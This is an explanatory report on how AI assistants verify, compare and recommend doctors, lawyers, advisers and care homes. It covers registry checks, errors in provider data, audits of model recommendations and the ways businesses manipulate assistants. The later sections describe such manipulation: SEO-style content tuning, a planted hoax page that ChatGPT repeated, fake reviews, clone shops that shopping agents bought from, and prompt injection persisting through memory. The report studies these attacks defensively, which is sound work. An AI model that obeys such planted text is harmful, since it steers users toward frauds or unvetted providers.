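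2. Confirm that the license is active. An NPI is no substitute, because, as CMS (the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare) explains, having one does not ensure that a provider holds a license. The state medical board's record does. In the UK, the GMC distinguishes doctors who are merely registered from those who also hold a license to practice, and a patient needs the latter. For solicitors the assistant should check the firm as well as the person, since a solicitor can remain qualified after the firm has closed.

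3. Confirm the specialty. A US medical license generally does not restrict a doctor to one field, so it cannot show that someone is a trained plastic surgeon. The specialty boards' directories can, and the GMC keeps a Specialist Register for the same purpose. The assistant has to know which board counts. In Gupta and colleagues' sample, 12 of the doctors who were not plastic surgeons had links to the American Board of Cosmetic Surgery, whose certification, they argue, does not require equivalent surgical training despite the similar name.

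4. Confirm the location and contact details. The assistant should compare the registry's address with the provider's own website, and take the phone number from whichever source the regulator vouches for. This is especially important in finance. Fraudsters set up "clone firms" that copy a real firm's name and reference number but give their own phone number, so a firm can pass the first two checks while the number on the web page leads to a criminal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority advises people to use the contact details on its own register.

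5. Date the check. The assistant should store the date on which it consulted each record, and check the license again when the next user asks. Old pages outlast the businesses they describe. In an audit of AI recommendations in Bali, *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), the systems named only one venue the researchers could not verify, in more than 12,000 mentions, but recommended permanently closed ones 93 times.

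The assistant should normally remove a name that fails any of the first three steps. A conflict over the address is less serious, since doctors move and often work at two sites, and a further search may settle it. If the assistant drops a real doctor, a patient in a large city loses very little because there are others to name. The harm to the doctor is greater, and a strict rule will keep excluding the same suburban and recently renamed practices, so the assistant should try a second spelling and the surrounding towns before it gives up.

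### Which registries to use

| Field | United States | United Kingdom | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | State medical boards; specialty boards; NPI Registry | GMC register | US licensing is split by state; the GMC's register does not give a practice address |
| Lawyers | State bars or courts | Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for solicitors in England and Wales | No single official US list; Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators |
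| Financial advisers | SEC's adviser database; state regulators for smaller firms | Financial Services Register | Authorization for one activity does not cover every other |
| Care homes | Medicare's Care Compare | Care Quality Commission, for England | Care Compare omits assisted living |
| Plumbers | State or city licensing boards | Gas Safe Register, for gas work | General plumbing needs no license in the UK |

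Some of these records are easier for a program to read than others. The NPI Registry offers a free live lookup, and the SEC publishes its adviser data as files. But many state boards and bars, as well as the GMC, provide a public form that searches for one person at a time. Web search engines find pages that already exist, and a form's results usually don't exist until someone fills it in. This may be one reason why so few of the citations for doctors were to government sources. Developers can fix the problem by giving the assistant a tool that queries the registry directly, where the regulator permits it.

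### Errors in the records

The databases that programs can read most easily are also some of the least reliable. The NPI Registry draws on a CMS database of information that providers submit about themselves. According to Brown University's guide to that database, CMS does not independently verify most of the content, so a listed specialty is closer to a provider's own claim than to a credential. Changes also do not pass automatically between the NPI database and a provider's Medicare enrollment record, according to *National Provider Identifier (NPI)* by Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims and enrollment. A doctor who moves and updates only one of them will have a different address in each.

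CMS now also publishes a single *National Provider Directory*, in files so large that it warns against opening them in Excel. Eugene Vestel, who runs an open-source project that audits the directory, compared the April 2026 release with the NPI database. *The State of the National Provider Directory* (Vestel, 2026) reports that 3.49% of the directory's 10.9 million NPIs were deactivated and another 0.79% were missing from the database. His copy of the database was two months older than the directory, which could account for some of the missing numbers. These errors affect more than 400,000 entries, but the error rate of about 4% is much lower than the rates at which models invent doctors, so the directory is still well worth checking.

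Business names are harder to match than people's names. Vestel found that 94.9% of individual practitioners' names matched exactly between the two sources, but only 56.3% of organizations' names did. Ignoring punctuation and endings such as "LLC" raised the figure for organizations to 88.0%, and accepting close spellings raised it to 98.8%. Accepting close spellings also creates false matches, since it would match "Smith Medical" with "Smith Medicare". An assistant can use this method to find candidates, but it should confirm them by number or address.

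The directory's dates are misleading too. Nearly every record has a "last updated" date, but Vestel showed that this is the date CMS exported the file, so an address that hasn't been updated for years can look current. AINPI (2026), the same project, found that the number of location records fell by 61% between the April and May releases, from about 3.5 million to 1.4 million, while the number of practitioners barely changed. That many offices would not have closed in a month, so CMS must have changed what it included. An assistant that treated a missing address as proof of a closed practice would have rejected many working doctors in May.

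Insurers' directories are worse, and patients depend on them to find out how much a doctor will cost them. In 2025 CMS added a doctor search to Medicare Plan Finder, the website where older Americans compare private Medicare Advantage plans. KFF Health News' *Error-Ridden Medicare Advantage Directory May Confuse Seniors* summarizes an October 2025 Washington Post investigation that found the tool frequently gave wrong and conflicting information. House Ways and Means Democrats (2025) complained that work on the tool had begun only in July, a few months before millions of people had to choose a plan.

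Some of the errors would be hard for an assistant to detect. KFF's *Is Medicare’s New Provider Search Tool a Step in the Right Direction?* describes several versions of one address, some marked as in the plan's network and others as outside it. If a doctor belonged to no Medicare Advantage plan in the area, the tool displayed a message that no providers were found, although most such doctors accept traditional Medicare. An assistant that took this message literally might wrongly tell a patient that their doctor did not exist.

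CMS is letting people who chose a plan because of a directory error switch during 2026, though only by telephone, according to *NEW Special Election Period for Incorrect Provider Information in Medicare Plan Finder*. It also plans to collect directory data directly from insurers instead of from an outside vendor, as Becker's reported in *CMS plans beta launch of federal provider directory*. That should remove some of the duplicates, but the House Democrats' letter also complained of the "historic inaccuracy" of the network information that insurers supply. Until those records improve, an assistant can report that a directory lists a doctor as in-network on a given date, and should tell the patient to confirm it with both the doctor's office and the insurer before booking.

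## Comparing providers on quality and disciplinary record

A doctor can pass every check described above and still be a poor choice. In California, for example, the medical board can put a doctor on probation for incompetence or fraud, and the doctor usually keeps an active license. An assistant that has confirmed the license still has to find out how good the doctor is, but in most professions nobody publishes a direct measure of quality.

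### What can be known about quality

The available evidence consists mainly of disciplinary findings, outcome measures, official ratings, peer awards and reviews.

Disciplinary findings are the most trustworthy warning, because a regulator has usually weighed the evidence and heard the provider's side. But they are uncommon, so a clean record doesn't help much in choosing between providers. About one in twenty firms on the SEC's adviser roster has a disclosure of any kind, and that disclosure may be a criminal conviction, a mere charge or an old suspension.

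Outcome measures come closest to what a patient wants to know, but a raw death rate makes surgeons who accept the sickest patients look worse. States that publish surgeons' results therefore adjust for how sick the patients were. They divide the number of deaths by the number a statistical model predicted, then multiply by the statewide death rate. If three patients died where the model predicted four, and the statewide rate is 2%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 1.5%.

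Such figures are rare. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, found only five US states that published them for individual heart surgeons in 2015. The figures are also noisy. The average death rate within 30 days of coronary bypass surgery was 1.68%, so a surgeon of average skill would have almost a one-in-five chance of having no deaths in 100 operations.

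Official ratings, such as Medicare's stars for nursing homes and hospitals, combine many measures into one score. This makes providers easy to compare, but experts dispute how much some measures should count. Peer awards depend on nominations by other professionals, who may know a colleague's reputation better than the colleague's results. Reviews record what patients and customers noticed.

### How well reviews and awards track clinical quality

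Many patients treat reviews as a measure of medical skill. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* (2020) cites a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid a doctor on the same basis.

Okike and colleagues tested whether ratings deserve this trust by comparing the online scores of 590 heart surgeons with their adjusted death rates. The correlation was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and the quarter with the highest both averaged 4.4 out of 5. The surgeons had a median of only four reviews each, and their death rates were also uncertain, so the study could have missed a weak link. Even if there is one, patients would have trouble using it because they have the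 same few reviews to go on.

Reviews are somewhat better at detecting misconduct. Liu, Goldberg and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Web-Based Physician Ratings and Physician Disciplinary Convictions*, matched Canadian doctors disciplined between 2000 and 2013 with similar doctors who had clean records. In the 312 pairs where both doctors had ratings, the disciplined doctors averaged 3.62 and the others 4.00. But the scores overlapped so much that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen disciplined doctor would outscore a randomly chosen undisciplined one more than a third of the time. For doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct, there was almost no gap (3.83 against 3.86).

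Murphy, Awad and colleagues (2017), in *Web-Based Physician Ratings for California Physicians on Probation*, found a similar difference, 3.7 against 4.0, for 410 doctors on probation. Patients gave lower scores to doctors on probation for incompetence, fraud or poor record-keeping, but not to those on probation for sexual misconduct or addiction. The rating site Healthgrades displayed the probation in 84% of the cases the researchers checked, but this made no significant difference to the doctor's score. An assistant that took only the star rating from such a page would miss the probation notice.

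Hospital ratings seem more informative than doctor ratings, possibly because a hospital collects many more reviews than a single doctor does. Murphy and colleagues summarize several studies in which hospitals with better online ratings had lower death and infection rates.

The evidence on awards is less direct. The research firm Castle Connolly publishes lists of "Top Doctors" based on nominations by other physicians. *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews* (Geng, Riveros and colleagues, 2026) compared those lists with patients' ratings of US surgeons, collected in late 2022 and early 2023. Of the 201,154 surgeons in the study, 158,630 had at least one rating. On Healthgrades, the median score was 4.36 for surgeons with the award and 4.20 for those without it. Surgeons with the award also had many more ratings, a median of 15 against 6. *The Validity of Online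 Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) covered 41,104 doctors in ten large cities, of whom 1,142 were on a list of top doctors. Overall, patients rated listed and unlisted doctors alike, although ratings differed in four specialties, including family medicine and pediatrics.

The two studies show that patients and fellow doctors mostly reward different things. Neither study examined clinical results, so they don't show whether either group can identify the most skillful doctors. How much the award distinguishes a doctor also depends on the field, since 27% of colorectal surgeons hold it but only 6% of obstetricians and gynecologists do.

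*Provider attributes correlation analysis to their referral frequency and awards* (2016) found that the number of reviews a doctor had predicted referrals and awards better than the review scores did, and recommended that search sites emphasize the number. An assistant should be wary of this advice. The number of reviews, like referrals and awards, depends partly on how well known a doctor is, so the finding may only show that well-known doctors get more of all three.

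Reviews on a business's own website deserve even less weight. Hencke reports in *Revealed* that the charity Blind Justice UK studied 486 reviews on 22 law firms' websites and concluded that the firms removed critical ones.

### The quality of the providers that models recommend

Ibrahim and Zaki checked official records of quality or misconduct for the recommended providers that matched a registry entry. They believe no earlier audit had done this. The table gives their results from August 2026. The doctors' scores come from Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which raises or lowers doctors' payments according to their performance.

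| Measure | All providers | gpt-oss-120b, from memory | gpt-5.6-terra, from memory | gpt-5.6-terra, with search | Citations to government sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes, average stars | 2.88 | Too few matches | 3.40 | 4.44 | 35.8% |
| Hospitals, average stars | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 10.4% |
| Doctors, average MIPS score | 84.1 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 0.3% |
| Advisory firms with a disclosure | 5.1% | 39.4% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 20.7% |

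The clearest success was in recommending nursing homes. With search, gpt-5.6-terra picked homes that averaged about one and a half stars more than the typical home in the same metropolitan areas. Its picks from memory were also better than average, but search tripled the advantage.

The model's sources probably explain much of this. About 88% of its answers about nursing homes cited at least one government page, nearly always Medicare's Care Compare, which displays the star ratings. Only 1% of its answers about doctors cited a government page. Ibrahim and Zaki treat the link between sources and quality as an association, not a proven cause.

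The nursing home result is also partly circular, because the model apparently looked up star ratings and the researchers then judged its choices by the same ratings. The result shows that an assistant can find and follow an official measure, which is useful, but not that residents of those homes receive better care in ways the stars don't measure. The average also covers only the 71% of recommended homes that matched the registry.

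Hospitals have Medicare stars too, yet the ones the model chose were rated no better than average. There may be so many commercial rankings and articles about hospitals that the official ratings have little influence on the model's choices. Or the overall rating may be the wrong test, since a famous teaching hospital can be excellent for a difficult operation and still have only three stars. The audit doesn't show whether the model had good reasons for choosing such a hospital.

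The doctors' scores are the least useful. Medicare publishes them for only a selected group of clinicians, so the slightly higher average with search may reflect who has a score. The open-weight model's average of 84.2 is what a random draw from the file would produce, which is consistent with its matches being coincidences. An assistant can replace marketing pages with a better source for nursing homes, but no equally good source exists for most doctors.

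### Misconduct among financial advisory firms

Search had its largest effect on the disciplinary records of recommended firms. When gpt-5.6-terra answered from memory, 18.3% of the advisory firms it recommended that matched the SEC's roster had a misconduct disclosure, 3.6 times the rate among all firms on the roster. The open-weight model's rate was 39.4%, or 7.7 times the roster's. With search, gpt-5.6-terra's rate fell to 1.7%, about a third of the roster's.

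Firm size explains much of the excess. Larger firms have more employees who could get into trouble, and models answering from memory mostly name large firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% of those on the roster have a disclosure, compared with 31.5% of those gpt-5.6-terra recommended from memory. That is 1.4 times the roster rate, down from 3.6 times before accounting for size. For the open-weight model, comparing firms of similar size reduces the ratio from 7.7 to 2.7.

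Repetition explains some of the rest. When Ibrahim and Zaki counted each firm once, however often gpt-5.6-terra had named it from memory, the share with a disclosure fell from 18.3% to 9.0%. Among large firms alone, the remaining difference could be due to chance. So the model was repeatedly recommending a few large firms with disclosures. This matters for users, who are most likely to encounter the firms a model names most often, but it is weaker evidence that the model generally favors firms with records of misconduct.

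Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that news coverage explains the pattern. Models retain more information about the firms that people write about most, and people write a lot about firms under investigation. This is plausible, but only the developers can check it against the training data.

The improvement with search also has two parts. Large firms made up 55% of gpt-5.6-terra's matched recommendations from memory but only 13% with search. If disclosure rates within each size group had stayed the same, this shift toward small firms would have lowered the model's overall rate from 18.3% to about 6%, which is roughly three-quarters of the improvement. The rest came from choosing cleaner firms of a given size. Among large firms, the rate with search was 8.8%, compared with 22.6% on the roster.

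Choosing a small firm lowers the chance that somebody there has a disciplinary record, but it may do much less to lower the chance that the client's own adviser has one, which should matter more to the client. The SEC's data on firms cannot settle the effect on individual advisers, so an assistant that recommends an adviser should check that person's record as well as the firm's. It should also read what the disclosure concerns, since Ibrahim and Zaki counted grave and minor events equally.

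### Chatbots and sanctioned law firms

Search gave no such protection in the tests that Blind Justice UK published in September 2026. After being recommended a penalized firm for Doncaster and a closed one for Maidenhead, Edward Romain asked the same three chatbots whether a particular firm in Norwich was a good choice. According to So, none of them mentioned that the regulator had fined the firm for failing to replace clients' money.

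The Norwich answers are in some ways the most troubling, because the chatbots had only one firm to investigate. They drew on Google listings and review sites and did not mention regulatory decisions. They supplied that information only when Romain asked specifically about discipline, though they could have found it earlier if they had looked. Few people choosing a solicitor would think to ask, so the assistant should search for disciplinary findings on every candidate unprompted.

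Romain's tests were very small and had no base rate. Without knowing how many conveyancing firms in Doncaster had been sanctioned, one cannot tell whether the chatbots favored sanctioned firms or merely failed to avoid them. The advisory-firm audit could answer that question because the SEC publishes its records as files that researchers can download and count.

Blind Justice UK has called on the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) to do something similar: release sanctions as open, machine-readable data and stop removing decisions after three years. It also wants review sites to add the SRA's decisions to firms' profiles, and AI developers to make their chatbots check the register. Open data would help most, since every assistant could then run the check easily. Keeping decisions online indefinitely is harder to justify for minor offenses, because an assistant might repeat a small fine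 from ten years ago to every potential client. If old decisions stay public, the assistant should leave out trivial decisions and give the date and reason for the rest.

### What sways a model's choice between doctors

Audits of real providers cannot easily show why a model prefers one to another, because a doctor with a high rating may also have more reviews, a famous employer and a familiar name. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) uses invented doctors to separate these factors.

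The study used short profiles of family doctors, with details varied at random. A profile might describe Dr. Priya Sharma, rated 4.7 from 85 reviews, with 18 years in practice and a $140 fee. Every doctor was board-certified and practiced near the patient. In each trial, a model saw five profiles and had to choose one and give a brief reason. The patient was either new in town, chronically ill or uninsured. Seven models produced 40,068 usable responses, working only from the profiles and without searching the web.

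A model choosing at random would pick each doctor 20% of the time. The effects below are changes in that probability, in percentage points.

| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +8.1 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
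| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| University hospital affiliation | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 (could be chance) |

Patient ratings had the largest effect, mostly because of the difference between 4.3 and 4.7. Each list had five doctors and three possible ratings, so about 87% of lists included at least one doctor with a 4.7, and a doctor with a 4.3 was usually listed with a higher-rated one. The models gave the most weight to a measure that, for heart surgeons at least, shows no clear relation to clinical results. But the profiles contained no outcome data or disciplinary records, so the experiment does not show whether the models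 would have given better evidence more weight.

Gillani and Baig also expressed the effects in dollars. A doctor lost 20 points for a $100 rise in the fee, or 0.2 points per dollar, so the 31.4 points from the higher rating were worth about $157 a visit. The same rating was worth about $366 for the patient who was new in town and about $47 for the uninsured one. A good adviser would adjust to the patient's budget in this way.

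The effect of list position has no such justification, because it is unrelated to the doctors' merits. The second and third doctors listed did about as well as the first, but the fourth and fifth did worse. A developer can largely cancel out this effect by running the comparison several times, with the doctors in a different order each time.

Names had small effects. When people judge otherwise identical applicants in studies, they have generally favored White-sounding names, but here the effects went the other way. Hispanic women gained 5.7 points over White men, the largest gap between White men and any other group. Gillani and Baig suggest that fairness training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

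Some of the apparent ethnic effect may come from the particular names used, which is a serious problem for these group estimates. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had four first names and four surnames, and the researchers had planned a placebo test to confirm that only the group mattered. If so, the models should have chosen different names from the same group equally often, but they did not. A different selection of names might therefore have produced different estimates. The failed test still counts against the models, because it suggests that a doctor's name can affect their choice in ways that go beyond gender and ethnicity.

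The models' explanations revealed almost none of this. The researchers coded 21,143 reasons. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned the rating and 42% to 56% mentioned price. Gender or ethnicity appeared in no more than 0.03% of any model's reasons. This omission does not prove concealment, because a reason of one or two sentences has little room for minor factors. But a model's reasons are a poor way to find out whether names influenced it. Removing the names before the model compares the profiles would be more reliable than checking its reasons afterward.

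The study's other main weakness is that its seven models are much weaker than the assistants people used in late 2026. Six were open-weight models with roughly three to eight billion parameters, and the seventh was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, from 2024. Gillani and Baig also tried four newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, on 50 of the lists. These models favored high ratings and low fees as strongly as the original seven. They chose doctors with East Asian names 31–36% of the time and those with White names 12–19% of the time, a pattern absent from the main experiment. But all four were given the same 50 lists, so if the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better profiles there, all four would have appeared to prefer them. The researchers ran this pilot inside a coding tool with different settings and did not treat it as a test of any hypothesis.

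### Comparing two providers

Suppose a user in Denver has found two family doctors, one with 4.7 stars from 85 reviews and the other with 4.9 stars from 12. The assistant should first check both doctors' records with the state medical board, because a recent finding of incompetence against either would outweigh any difference in stars. If both records are clean, it should look for an outcome measure or official rating that covers the care the user needs. For family doctors it will probably find nothing useful, so it will have to rely on the reviews.

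Whether 4.9 is really better than 4.7 depends on how much individual reviews vary. Assume a standard deviation, or typical spread, of one star. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages, known as its standard error, is then

√(1²/85 + 1²/12) ≈ 0.31 stars.

The observed difference of 0.2 stars is smaller than its standard error of 0.31. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about −0.4 to +0.8 stars. The reviews are compatible with the second doctor being much better liked or with the first being better liked, so the assistant cannot tell which is the case. Each doctor would need about 190 reviews before a gap of 0.2 stars became statistically significant.

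One star is a generous assumption here, since an average of 4.9 leaves little room for low ratings. But a simpler check leads to the same conclusion. If the next patient gave each doctor one star, their order would reverse, because the doctor with 12 reviews would drop from 4.9 to about 4.6 while the doctor with 85 would stay at roughly 4.7.

Geng and colleagues found that US surgeons had a median of 10 ratings, and that very high and very low scores were concentrated among surgeons with fewer than 10 ratings. An assistant that sorts doctors by average score will therefore tend to rank those with a few enthusiastic reviews first.

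A standard remedy is to move each score toward the average for the field, and to move it further when there are fewer reviews. The assistant could add ten imaginary reviews at 4.1 stars, close to the average in Geng and colleagues' data, to each doctor's total. The first doctor's score would then be 4.64 and the second's 4.54. This reverses their order, but the choice of ten is arbitrary and the new gap is no more meaningful than the old one. The adjustment helps keep doctors with few reviews from dominating a long list, but the assistant should not use it to choose between these two.

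The assistant should tell the user that patients like both doctors and that the scores don't show which is better. It can then compare things it can establish, such as fees, distance, languages spoken and who has an appointment this week. The models in Gillani and Baig's experiment declined to choose, or called the doctors equal, in only 0.39% of their responses.

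## Resisting businesses that try to manipulate the answer

The comparison of the two Denver doctors assumed their reviews were reliable. But a doctor who wants more patients has a reason to change what an assistant reads, and so does a rival. A registry check will catch an invented provider, but it is much less effective against a licensed one who exaggerates.

### Where outsiders can act

Most outsiders can't alter the model itself, but they can alter much of what it reads when it searches.

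| Point of entry | What an outsider can change | Why it is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages the assistant retrieves | Claims about a provider, including rankings | Advertising can look like journalism |
| Reviews | The number of reviews, the scores and the stories | Review sites often can't tell who was really a customer |
| Directory entries | Specialties, locations and awards | Many directories do not check what providers submit |
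| Impersonating sites | The web address, phone number or payment details | The name and license belong to a real provider |
| Text addressed to the model | Instructions, including ones the assistant saves for later | The user may never see the text |

AI assistants seem to rely on reviews most when users are about to choose. The marketing agency Seer Interactive and the review site Trustpilot analyzed more than 800,000 AI answers. According to Seer Interactive's *The Signal* (2026), review sites made up 3% of citations when users were first exploring a subject and 23.5% as they neared a decision. Trustpilot benefits from that conclusion, but it is plausible because reviews are a natural source for answering which firm to pick.

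### Generative engine optimization

Businesses have long paid consultants to make their pages rank higher in search results. *Generative engine optimization* is the similar practice of changing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend its owner more often. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) named the practice and ran the first experiment on it.

The researchers collected 10,000 questions and gave the top five Google results for each to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. They then rewrote one of the five pages, trying nine methods in turn, and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to text near the start. The best method, adding quotations, raised the page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered its share slightly.

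The experiment behind this result measured only what happens after an assistant retrieves a page, not whether it would find the page, because the rewritten page was always among the five that the model received. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, explains that the result therefore does not support the promise marketers often make of 40% more visibility in ChatGPT.

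Suppose an assistant retrieves a clinic's page for 5% of the relevant questions, and the page supplies 20% of the answer when it is retrieved. Averaged over all the questions, the clinic's share is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Increasing the page's share of those answers by 40%, from 20% to 28%, would raise the average to only 1.4%, while retrieving the page twice as often would raise it to 2%.

The gains also come at other pages' expense, because the five shares add up to 100%. Adding references more than doubled the share of pages that Google had ranked fifth, but pages ranked first lost 30% of theirs. If every clinic in a town hires a consultant, much of the benefit may cancel out. More worrying for referrals, Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require the statistics they added to be true, so a false figure might have worked as well as a real one.

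Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies with a lasting effect across several platforms on whether assistants find a page or what users do afterward. Few researchers had tested for such effects, so techniques that produce them may still exist.

Newer measurements suggest that relevance to the question matters more than polish. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes work by Bajemon and Rochet, who found that how early an assistant cited a page was only weakly related to a general score for the page's content, and much more closely related to the page's relevance to the question. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that ChatGPT's candidate pages varied substantially when the same question was repeated, and that ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages that kept reappearing. These data are observational, so publishing more pages would not necessarily help a business.

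*Invisible to the Machine*, an August 2026 audit of cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali, found that venues with their own website had 1.9 times the odds of being recommended as venues without one, after accounting for other factors. More reviews and more mentions on other sites were also associated with better odds. Star ratings had no clear relationship with whether a venue was recommended, though they helped predict which of the recommended venues came first. The company that ran and funded the audit has a commercial interest in the subject, and the associations may not be causal. Still, they suggest that a mediocre business with many web pages about it can displace a better one with few.

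### Why questions with few sources are easiest to capture

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used his own website to rank technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says Claude may only have been slower to pick it up.

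The subject of Germain's page was so obscure that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. The answer was easy to manipulate because no other pages competed with Germain's or contradicted it. If an assistant reads five pages and the web has a thousand good ones on the question, a false page has to outrank nearly all of them to be read, and the other four will probably contradict it. But if there are only three other relevant pages, the assistant will read the false one too, however bad it is.

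Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with her own article but failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because several pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the assistant counted mentions of his victory in his favor even when they denied it.

Both companies' products later stopped repeating the claim. When Gizmodo asked, Google's summary answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of famous tech reporters, then, when asked for real data, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. That analysis was right, but the hoax had been in the news by then, and a law firm's inflated ranking of itself will rarely get such attention.

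Searches for local professionals often have few sources too. Many pages discuss what estate lawyers do, but far fewer discuss estate lawyers in Boise, and perhaps only two or three discuss those who handle family farms. Each detail a user adds to get a more useful answer leaves fewer pages that could expose a false one. The remaining pages often belong to the providers themselves. Ibrahim and Zaki found that citations for doctors came mostly from health systems' marketing and from booking sites.

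Germain says businesses are already misleading assistants on subjects that include lawyers and retirement accounts. Gizmodo reports that he found answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended. He also mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product or service of some kind cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. He does not identify the study, so the figure is only a rough indication.

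Assistants differ a good deal in how easily they are fooled. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) covers a test by the marketing agency Fractl, in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. That is the worst result, and the average may be much lower. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment* describes an older test by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which two versions of ChatGPT handled 53 or 54 of 56 questions about an invented brand correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40% of them. Gemini often did not treat the brand as real because it found no trace of it elsewhere. That is also a sensible response to an unknown law firm that claims to be the best in the state.

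### Fake reviews

Shukla, Goh and Agarwal studied 35,000 reviews of doctors and dentists published on an Indian platform between 2015 and 2017. They found a security flaw that let clinics pose as patients and review themselves. According to HealthDay's *Fake doctor reviews look more trustworthy than real ones, study finds* (2026), they reported the flaw to the platform, which then identified 8,313 fake reviews, almost a quarter of the total. Other sites may have far fewer, since the flaw made cheating unusually easy on this one.

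The researchers compared real and fake reviews in a sample of 5,000. The fakes were longer and contained more about symptoms, diagnoses and treatment, which real patients tend to keep private. They also received more "helpful" votes from the platform's users and higher trustworthiness scores. However, Medical Economics' *Patients trust fake physician reviews more than real ones, study finds* (2026) explains that language models produced the trustworthiness scores. This makes the study weaker evidence about patients but more relevant to assistants, because it suggests that a model reading reviews may prefer the fakes.

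An assistant should therefore look for themes that recur across many reviews, as HealthDay advises patients to do, and give little weight to any single review, however vivid.

A rating based on few reviews is easier to manipulate. A doctor with ten reviews averaging 4.3 stars needs only 14 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.7, while a doctor with 400 reviews would need 534. In Gillani and Baig's experiment with invented doctors, the same increase raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by about 23 percentage points. The adjustment described earlier, which pulls scores based on few reviews toward the average, reduces the benefit of posting a few fake reviews but can't remove it.

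Businesses can also use fake reviews to attack competitors. Medical Economics quotes a lawyer whose client, a family doctor, woke up to dozens of false reviews on several platforms. Subpoenas traced them to another family doctor one county away. A doctor attacked this way can say little in public, because American privacy law prevents doctors from confirming that a reviewer was ever a patient, or denying it in any detail. A sudden run of bad reviews is therefore weak evidence against a doctor, and the lack of a reply shouldn't count against the doctor either.

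A Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews in the US since October 2024, with civil penalties for businesses that knowingly break it. The rule may deter some clinics, but assistants will still encounter fake reviews that platforms have failed to remove.

### Impersonating sites

Some sites impersonate a real business to exploit its reputation. The best recent figures on this are for shops. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands in September 2026. The Verge reported the findings in November, and *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives the main results. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When an answer included a risky site, the assistant recommended shopping there 57% of the time, mentioned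 it without comment 34% and warned the user away 9%.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that the test produced 6,795 answers. About 9% of them contained a risky site, and roughly 5% recommended one. Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a fraudster could take them over later, and it wrote the questions itself instead of collecting them from real shoppers. It also sells protection against the problem it was measuring. The rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so a single figure could soon be out of date.

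The pattern matters more for referrals than the exact rate. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for less famous ones. They were most common in answers to questions about regional sites or international delivery, where they appeared 16% of the time. The assistants sometimes invented a regional store for a brand that had none. A small professional practice resembles the less famous brands, and nearly every question about one is local.

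Fraudsters can also impersonate businesses that have closed. They copied the website of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley after it was no longer an independent chain, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, reports that ChatGPT linked to the copies, which offered discounts of up to 80% and stole customers' payment details. A solicitors' firm that has shut down also leaves behind a name, reviews and a web address.

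Such errors are more dangerous when the assistant can act on them. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a November test in which nine models completed 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never did, so current models can avoid at least the obvious traps. Checking contact details against the regulator's record therefore matters most when an assistant books appointments or pays deposits.

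### Text addressed to the model

Some businesses write instructions for the assistant. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, in which the model wrongly treats an outsider's text as an instruction from someone it should obey. The effect can outlast the conversation if the assistant has a memory feature that saves facts and preferences for later use.

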